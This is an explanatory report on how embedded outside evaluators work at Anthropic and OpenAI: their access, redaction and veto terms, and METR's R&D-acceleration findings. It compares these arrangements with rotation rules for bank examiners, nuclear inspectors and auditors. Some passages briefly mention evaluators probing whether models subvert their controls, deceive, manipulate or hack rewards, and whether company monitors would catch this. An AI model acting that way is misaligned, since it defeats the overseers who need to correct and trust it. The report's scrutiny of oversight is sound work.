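OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce has a six-week pilot on OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team will examine how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the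 task.

METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model through rewards. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess the systems that monitor its models. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer, though it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well be useful to OpenAI, but an evaluator that reports mainly to the company is a weaker check on it than Apollo or METR.

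### How the terms compare

The right to publish had been much weaker a few months earlier. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its text. METR had an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

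Anthropic had an even broader right over a review that METR published on 20 October, five days after the announcement about embedded staff. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. The three reviewers had started under the old arrangement and saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. They expected different terms in future.

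Under the new arrangement Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports, though it can still require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. The main terms at the two companies are:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
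| Scope | Risk assessments; Amodei's pledge also covers safety commitments, incidents and training | Agreed separately with each organisation |
| Team and duration | Six people; "ongoing" access | Apollo: six people, four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, data, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Veto over conclusions | None | None over Apollo's findings as such, but limits on using staff interviews |
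| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Delay | METR's November assessment came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI can ask evaluators to delay publication |
| Staff interviews | METR published some of what employees told it in the autumn | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
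| Ending the arrangement | No law requires Anthropic to continue | Pilots run for a fixed time; no law requires OpenAI to renew them |
| Rotation of staff | Amodei's pledge sets no term for individual evaluators | The headings of OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods but not rotation |

The rule on interviews could matter most at OpenAI. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. The rule protects the company from rumours and misunderstandings, and a formal confirmation is better evidence than an informal remark. But evaluators talk to employees partly to learn things that the records leave out, which are the hardest to establish independently.

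Apollo has some protection against abuse of the rule because it can tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, how the refusal limits its conclusions, and how redactions affect its findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement. They don't give readers the missing evidence, but they make it harder to present a partial investigation as complete.

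Rotation matters less in a six-week pilot than in an arrangement with no end date. METR already knows Anthropic well, having published at least nine assessments of the company's models and safety work between October 2025 and November 2026. Replacing the six individuals with others from the same small organisation would only partly reduce this familiarity. METR also has an agreement with OpenAI, so a blind spot in METR's methods could affect the assessment of both companies.

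### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

The first major result of deeper access was a report of about 100 pages, released on 5 November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked on it from 12 August, before Amodei's pledge, until 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

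Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that can be graded. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence came from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about how to set up the analysis. Other reasonable setups gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Possible explanations are that the index had understated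 Anthropic's earlier progress and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions add up, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on AI's share.

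In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this estimate need not contradict the factor of two, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail.

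The team also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Its central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No one could have made that criticism from the public version alone, so it is some of the best evidence so far for giving outsiders this access.

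METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, was similarly mixed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. According to Brinsa, the access still exceeded METR's expectations.

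### The evidence readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they concealed. It could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss.

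In the spring pilot with four companies, by contrast, METR had reported that no redactions were important to its conclusions except where it noted them. The subject may partly explain the difference, since data on how quickly a company's research is advancing are especially valuable to competitors. But deeper access generally exposes evaluators to more trade secrets, so they can become better informed while the public sees a smaller share of their evidence.

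Readers can follow much of the benchmark analysis, but its range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to show whether the acceleration was slight or very large. METR's estimate of about two also rested on evidence it could not share, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust that METR weighed this evidence well and reported it honestly. METR acknowledged that readers were relying on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

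Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned against this kind of reliance six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditors to simply verify a company's safety claims. Most of these claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Cotra wants outside evaluators to work more like scientists, developing hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other researchers would have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but could judge difficult questions for themselves.

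Cotra expects several benefits from openness. Companies could learn safety methods from one another in enough detail to copy them, which is difficult in private for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they have less to gain than company employees from moving fast. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. This last benefit matters for capture because a biased evaluator and a careful one could both report that the risk is low, and outsiders may be able to tell them apart only by their evidence.

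She accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. The November assessment is a harder case for her argument because Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and helping competitors build more powerful models faster could make the world less safe. Sharing a better way to monitor a model carries less of that risk.

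Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on similar grounds. Brinsa reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

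The reason is plausible, especially for algorithms, but only Anthropic and METR know how well it justifies each redaction. Anthropic made the final decisions alone, and it had a commercial interest in secrecy whether or not disclosure would have been dangerous. A government agency or a second evaluator without a stake in the company could read the redacted and unredacted versions and judge whether Anthropic had removed too much. Readers would still have to trust that reviewer, but it would not be defending its own conclusion or protecting its own secrets.

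### Too small and too easy to remove

The sharpest attack on Anthropic's plan came within days of Amodei's pledge. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because of its personal and financial ties to Anthropic. It also argues that, even without those ties, METR is too small and Anthropic can send it away.

METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, and Gyges doubted that more than a fraction of them directly evaluated models. Anthropic has thousands of employees and millions of users. Gyges concluded that METR could not even keep a record of what the company was doing. The November assessment partly supports this conclusion, since it involved two and a half people for 11 weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. A team that small can investigate one well-chosen question, as METR did, but is too small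 to monitor a whole company.

However, an evaluator does not need to be as large as the company it evaluates. If the company lets it choose what to examine, it can check a sample, focus on the most dangerous activities and use the company's own records. METR also has money to grow, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic spreads the work among other evaluators too, but they have less access and cannot fully replace a larger METR team.

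Gyges's objection about the power to remove evaluators is harder to answer. A bank cannot opt out of government supervision, but METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice". Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. METR acknowledged part of the problem in its November report, writing that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

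A company can also narrow an investigation without ending it. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the question, so the decision did not suppress a finding, but it left the public without an independent answer about whether Anthropic's use of computing power matched its stated priorities. METR disclosed the change and could do little more, because it had no power to compel cooperation.

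So far, the threat of losing access has not stopped METR from publishing criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other faults, a staff survey cited in the report had too small a sample and badly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access three months later, which suggests that criticism does not automatically lead to expulsion. However, METR did not tell Anthropic to stop a profitable project in either the May review or the November assessment. The threat of losing access will be tested more seriously when METR wants to publish something that could delay a major release.

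METR had already rejected part of the role that Gyges says it cannot fill. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it called informal tests "an excellent step forward" and supported trying them without the extra friction of a formal oversight relationship. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Neither statement answers Gyges's main objection, which is that the bank supervisors Amodei cited as a precedent have the authority of the state behind them.

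### OpenAI's pilots and Altman's pledge

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's four choices and noted that nobody had forced the company to make them. But he argued that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge, because none of them gave evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible, but it did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. He took the omission as a sign that the company was backing away from that pledge.

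OpenAI says that, depending on what an assessment needs, evaluators get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including model versions, source code, training data and discussions with staff. That is much more access than METR had in June. Unlike employees, though, evaluators agree with OpenAI in advance on which resources the assessment requires. For example, METR can set its own priorities within the largest reinforcement learning run, but following a clue to a different run could take it outside the agreed scope.

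Like Mowshowitz, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilots much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later it accepted narrower access at OpenAI, for a project announced as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

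OpenAI has called this a first phase, and there are reasons to start small. Each additional person with access to unreleased models and source code is another way for secrets to leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information, but a company could reasonably want to test the arrangements before opening more of its systems. The security risk justifies a cautious start more than permanent limits, since OpenAI could provide secure equipment and workspace, as Anthropic did.

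Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI will use the pilots as a step towards what Altman promised. Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their controls, and the other on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. Those lists should help readers judge how much the difference between the agreed access and an employee's access mattered in practice.

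## Resident inspectors in banks and nuclear plants: what rotation does

Dario Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. American regulators have stationed staff in large banks and nuclear plants for decades. They usually rotate these staff after some years so that daily contact does not lead them to adopt the industry's outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. Rotation addresses only part of the problem. In several documented failures, the people who yielded to industry were new to the job or were managers whom the rotation rules did not cover.

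### Examiners inside large American banks

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how well these three guard against capture. According to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks in March 2018, an average of 36 per bank. An examiner-in-charge leads each team, which works at the bank or in the OCC's offices with help from specialists who move between banks. The team must complete a full examination at least once every 12 months, which it does through a series of narrower ones.

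The law requires banks to give supervisors the information they ask for. Examiners who find a significant problem write to the bank's board. In more serious cases, the OCC can order the bank to stop what it is doing or put it into receivership. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* reported in 2017 that the Fed's team at a very large bank recommended the bank's rating, but a central committee had to approve it. The Fed also ran "horizontal" examinations of one issue, such as cyber-security, at several banks at once. Comparing banks this way can expose a team that has become too lenient with its own bank.

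The OCC moves each examiner-in-charge to a different bank every five years and makes team leads change positions every ten. But a team lead can stay at the same bank for 20 years by switching from credit risk to asset management. The senior managers above the examiners-in-charge do not have to rotate. GAO also criticised the OCC for judging its risk of capture only by how much its examiners rotated and the tone of its press coverage. The OCC ignored staff moves to and from the industry. It also required teams to delete drafts of key documents, and those drafts might have shown whether somebody had softened a finding. The OCC agreed with one of GAO's nine recommendations and disagreed with five.

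The FDIC lets an examiner lead no more than two examinations in a row at a small bank, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. It also rotates the examiners in charge at large banks, but not the case managers who oversee those banks' supervision. In interviews for GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), examiners at two banks described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with the banks that may have been inappropriate. Some examiners also said managers had changed or deleted their findings without consulting them. GAO recommended that case managers rotate, and the FDIC disagreed. The interviews were not a representative sample, so they cannot show whether managers who stay longer behave worse.

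### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why the bank had failed to see the crisis coming. ProPublica reports that Beim could ask anyone anything, provided the results stayed secret. His 27-page report of 2009 described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers who watered down findings to reach a consensus. Several staff believed that supervisors had paid "excessive deference to banks". One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked him to remove the remark, but he refused. The commission investigating the crisis made the report public in 2011, along with hundreds of other documents.

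One supervisor's remark that capture can set in within three weeks is weak evidence of how fast it happens. If the remark is right, moving examiners every few years, as the New York Fed typically did, comes too late. But much of what Beim found had little to do with length of service. According to passages quoted in CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), examiners found it demoralising when senior managers seemed not to back them against complaints from banks. Some blamed the deference on a lack of seniority and training, which frequent rotation could make worse. Beim wanted the New York Fed to hire people who might be disruptive, and to assess staff on qualities such as "willingness to contradict me".

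Carmen Segarra seemed to be that kind of person. She was a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance. The New York Fed hired her in October 2011, stationed her at Goldman Sachs and dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released excerpts in September 2014.

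Many of the recordings concern a deal from January 2012. The Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman a fee to hold some of its shares in a Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, considered the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain the New York Fed's non-objection. When a Goldman executive said the clause was only for the firm's own benefit, the examiners did not press the point. One of them later worried that pushing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. The law obliged Goldman to answer the examiners' questions, but they also valued the information it volunteered.

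The New York Fed fired Segarra after a different dispute. She had concluded that Goldman had no policy for handling conflicts of interest, and her boss spent much of a 40-minute meeting trying to change her mind. She sued, alleging retaliation, but a judge dismissed the case without ruling on its merits. The New York Fed said it had fired her "entirely on performance grounds" and rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. It also said it had taken steps to adopt Beim's recommendations and that staff had several ways to raise concerns.

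The recordings come from one side of a dispute and cannot establish why Segarra lost her job. Some of the caution they reveal had a legal basis, since the New York Fed's general counsel had told Silva not to claim powers the Fed lacked. The recordings are better evidence about rotation, because years inside the bank cannot explain the Goldman team's caution if its leader, Silva, had only just arrived. He had never worked as an examiner before he took over, and he had even helped Beim with the 2009 inquiry.

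### State and federal examiners compared

The best evidence on how much a verdict depends on the examiner comes from smaller banks. In the US, a state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state and either the Fed or the FDIC, which take turns examining it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this alternation as a natural experiment. Both agencies rated the same bank by the same rules, and a fixed schedule determined whose turn it was, so neither would seem stricter just because it supervised weaker banks or stepped in when a bank got into trouble.

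The study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Examiners assessed each bank every 12 or 18 months and rated it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The main analysis left out banks rated 4 or 5, but Amit Seru, one of the researchers, said including them did not change the results.

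Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse assets and lower profits under federal supervision, which suggests that federal examiners made them acknowledge bad loans sooner. Banks with more lenient state supervisors were later more likely to get into severe difficulty. This link is harder to interpret because a weak local economy can both make state supervisors more lenient and cause banks to fail.

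Agarwal and colleagues changed their explanation between drafts. In January 2012, they thought that industry capture and the characteristics of supervisory staff explained some of the differences between states. By April 2013, they attributed the gap to how much each regulator cared about the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They also tested whether corruption, including the prospect of jobs in banking, explained the states' leniency, and found no support for it. A state official who goes easy on a struggling local bank may simply be trying to protect local borrowers.

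This alternation differs from rotation within an agency because the bank gets a new institution as well as a new examiner. That makes it more like a test of the supervisors, and it revealed a difference that neither could have found by reviewing its own work. Researchers still use the alternation. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) treats the examiner a bank got early in the 2008 crisis as close to random, assuming that banks identified as troubled early also faced more scrutiny later.

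The Federal Reserve has become less willing to repeat the work of a bank's main supervisor. Its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) says staff cannot stop relying on that supervisor simply because they "might do examinations differently". This avoids duplicated work but gives up some chances to discover that two supervisors apply different standards.

### When examiners leave for the industry

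Segarra drew on her earlier work at Citigroup and Société Générale to challenge her colleagues' favourable view of Goldman's compliance. People who move from industry to a regulator can therefore make it stricter. The prospect of a job in industry can also help, if companies want to hire regulators who have shown they are good at their work.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues studied the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015). On average, lawyers who later left for private law firms had enforced the rules more aggressively, although the study found signs of the opposite in some groups. Elisabeth Kempf's *The job rating game* (2020) found that analysts at a credit rating agency whom investment banks later hired had given more accurate ratings than colleagues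 who rated similar securities at the same time, except when the security came from their future employer. A ban on all moves into industry would remove that conflict of interest, but it would also remove a reason to do good work.

### How long a nuclear inspector may stay

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, began stationing resident inspectors at them in 1978 and now has 119 at 57 sites. Congress worried from the start that inspectors would lose their objectivity through frequent contact with a plant's staff, and one of the first safeguards was a limit on how long they could stay at one site. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) recounts the limit's first two decades. Two records of the commission's decisions, both titled *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998; Safford,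 2025), describe later changes.

| Year | Longest stay at one site | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors when moving house was expensive |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO's warning that compulsory moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant, and experience for the NRC's other offices |
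| 1998 | 7 years | Budget |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

GAO estimated in 1983 that an inspector needed one to two years to get to know a plant fully. If it takes 18 months, an inspector is fully proficient for half of a three-year stay, 70 per cent of a five-year stay and 79 per cent of a seven-year stay. The latest change, which extended the limit from seven years to ten, raises this only to 85 per cent, a smaller gain than the earlier extensions brought. It also reduces compulsory moves. If all 119 inspectors stayed as long as they could, about 17 would have to move each year under a seven-year limit and 12 under a ten-year limit.

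In practice many leave much sooner. In November 1997 junior resident inspectors had been at their current site for an average of 1.4 years, less time than many would have needed to learn the plant. The programme had lost 39 inspectors in the previous financial year, more than a fifth of the total, and 17 had left the NRC. Callan thought the five-year limit appeared to have helped objectivity, but his data covered only experience and departures. The 1998 and 2025 decisions were also based on budgets and vacancies, not on evidence about whether inspectors become more lenient the longer they stay. In 2025 the commissioners asked staff to assess later how the change affected recruitment and retention.

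Commissioner Christopher Hanson explained his vote for the ten-year limit in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025). Inspectors live near their plants, so they have to move house when they are required to change sites. For *Benchmarking*, NRC staff had also looked at other agencies with resident staff. The Department of Energy sets no limit, and most of its site representatives stay at one facility for their whole career. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board dropped its guideline of three to five years in 2022 because it decided that filling posts mattered more than concerns about objectivity. These examples show that agencies can operate without limits, but they don't show that inspectors remain strict under those conditions.

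In 2024, the NRC loosened its rule by letting managers approve repeat stays by inspectors at the same site, even back to back, but another part of its guidance still set a seven-year maximum. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated a complaint about an inspector who completed a stay at one facility and later took a post at a neighbouring one run by the same company. It found no breach of policy, but warned that such inconsistency in the guidance could undermine trust in the NRC's integrity.

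The same office described a case that no limit on resident inspectors could have prevented. In August 2019, industry representatives met privately with NRC managers and asked them to halt experiments on a fire hazard caused by electrical faults. An NRC manager, who agreed with the industry's concerns about the test procedures, ordered the experiments stopped that day. The NRC later ran them under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000.

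The NRC also uses milder ways to keep inspectors objective. At sites that process nuclear fuel, inspectors must spend at least a week each year inspecting somewhere else, according to the manual that the NRC (2026) revised in June. A new inspector at one of these fuel sites normally overlaps with the old one for about three months. Visits elsewhere let inspectors compare their own plant with others, and the overlap keeps some of the knowledge that rotation would otherwise lose.

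### What happens when auditors change

Financial auditing provides more direct evidence on rotation. American law requires the partner who leads a company's audit to hand over to another partner after five years, but lets the audit firm stay. EU law also requires listed companies to change audit firms, generally after ten years.

Financial reporting is less reliable in the first years after a company changes its audit firm. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found fraud more likely in the first three years of a firm's work for a client and no more likely after many years. Most of those changes were voluntary, and companies with something to hide may change auditors more often. This is much less of a problem with evidence from Italy, which has long required listed companies to change firms after nine years. In *Are There Adverse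 Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new firms in Italy worked about 17 per cent more hours than normal in their first year, yet the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years than later.

Replacing only the audit partner loses less knowledge, because the rest of the team and its files remain, but it may also achieve less. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz used the American audit regulator's confidential data for *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021). They found no evidence that audits got worse during a partner's five-year term, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them.

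A Chinese study was more favourable to rotation. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. Departing partners may take more care when they know a successor will soon see their work. This benefit depends on whether the successor can examine the earlier files and reopen old conclusions.

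### What carries over to AI evaluators

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors are public employees, so the companies they inspect can't fire them. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI lack that protection. But Segarra's case and the FDIC interviews suggest that examiners also need protection from their own managers. METR and Apollo could provide some of that protection by letting staff who disagree with a published conclusion record their reasons, as the OCC does internally when examiners and their supervisors disagree.

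A contract alone cannot give evaluators a regulator's power to compel an AI company, because the company could refuse to renew it. Even supervisors who have that power may not use it. Bank supervisors had raised concerns about Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018, but GAO found that they took no enforcement action against either before both collapsed in 2023. Governments can also weaken their own supervisors. Central Banking's *Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts* describes plans to shrink the Fed's 500-person supervision division by the end of 2026. Newsday reported in 2025 that Fed governor Michael Barr had warned of "growing pressures to weaken supervision".

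The supply of evaluators limits rotation in AI more than relocation does. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so an evaluator could switch between them without moving house, and the NRC's main reason for longer stays hardly applies. If METR replaced its six evaluators at Anthropic every five years, it would need only about one new person a year. But METR is small, and bringing in a different organisation would give a more independent view but lose knowledge, as happened in Italian audits. OpenAI's first pilots are too short. Apollo's four months there are barely longer than the usual handover between two inspectors at a nuclear fuel site.

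Horizontal examinations would be easier to copy. METR's spring pilot at four companies already resembled one, although the companies took part voluntarily. Two evaluating organisations could also take turns assessing the same company, as state and federal examiners do with banks. This would show whether one was consistently more lenient. To compare their verdicts, they would need a common rating scale and criteria that stay the same between assessments. AI evaluators so far lack these, though bank examiners have them.

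## Conflict-of-interest rules for AI evaluators

Unlike bank examiners and nuclear inspectors, who draw public salaries and follow government ethics rules, AI evaluators have to find their own funding and have so far mostly written their own conflict-of-interest rules. A group of them published a standard in December 2025. A year later, a critic argued that it missed several common ties between evaluators and the companies they judge.

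### FrontierMath

An earlier dispute showed why evaluators needed such rules. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent, and Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. Few people noticed the acknowledgement until January 2025, when a contractor wrote online that many of the mathematicians had not known OpenAI was paying for the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back.

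Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said a contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until about the time of o3's launch, and admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness. OpenAI had promised orally not to train its models on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent. That version was a different model using less computing power, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI broke its promise. But readers in December had compared o3 with its rivals without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the exam and could see most of the answers. If Epoch had disclosed the funding from the start, mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and readers could have judged how far to trust the score.

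### The AI Evaluator Forum and AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of organisations that test AI systems. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members, among them METR, the think tank RAND, SecureBio and a research group at Princeton University. By November 2026 the Forum had twelve members.

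The Forum's standard, AEF-1, dates from 4 December 2025 and sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Conrad Stosz of Transluce was the lead author, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed. The people most affected by the standard therefore helped write it. This is common in young professions, and these people know best what evaluators need, but they also had a reason to avoid rules that their own organisations would fail. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions, so any gaps could matter well beyond the Forum.

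Some of the conditions that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises concern the work itself. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally study its internal workings. They need enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests. They must also control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how the results are presented.

The conditions on independence work in three different ways:

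- **Control.** The provider must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Policy.** The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- **Disclosure.** The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including any shares that a competitor of the provider holds in the evaluator.

A checklist turns these conditions into questions that evaluators answer for each evaluation. One question is whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct ...". The checklist lets readers compare evaluations quickly, but an evaluator who answers honestly may still leave out a tie that no question covers.

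### The open letter and Accenture

The AI Evaluator Forum addressed the issue of independence again after the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators. Its open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, had more than 100 signatories at first and later more than 200. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and three members of the EU's scientific panel (Miles Brundage, Adam Gleave and José Hernández-Orallo). All signed in a personal capacity.

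The letter's first condition is that no leading AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The signatories also want companies to:

- use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with company staff;
- let evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board;
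- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and make sure their funding survives unflattering results;
- give them access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is hard to reconcile with the first condition. Anthropic pays Accenture to act as an embedded evaluator, which need not break the condition if the payment does not depend on what Accenture finds. But in December 2025 the two companies had announced a multi-year partnership, under which Accenture planned to train about 30,000 employees to use Claude and to sell services built on it. If Accenture reported that Claude was unsafe, it would be criticising a product it recommends to its clients. Anthropic may have chosen Accenture because it has far more staff than METR and long experience of large companies' internal controls. The Forum cannot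 enforce its letter against either company.

### Past jobs and job offers

Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, criticised the Forum's members in a blog post on 28 November 2026. Some of those involved pointed him to AEF-1 in response. After reading the roughly 19-page document, he set out five objections on 3 December in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). He noted that almost all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, although medical researchers have studied conflicts of interest for decades.

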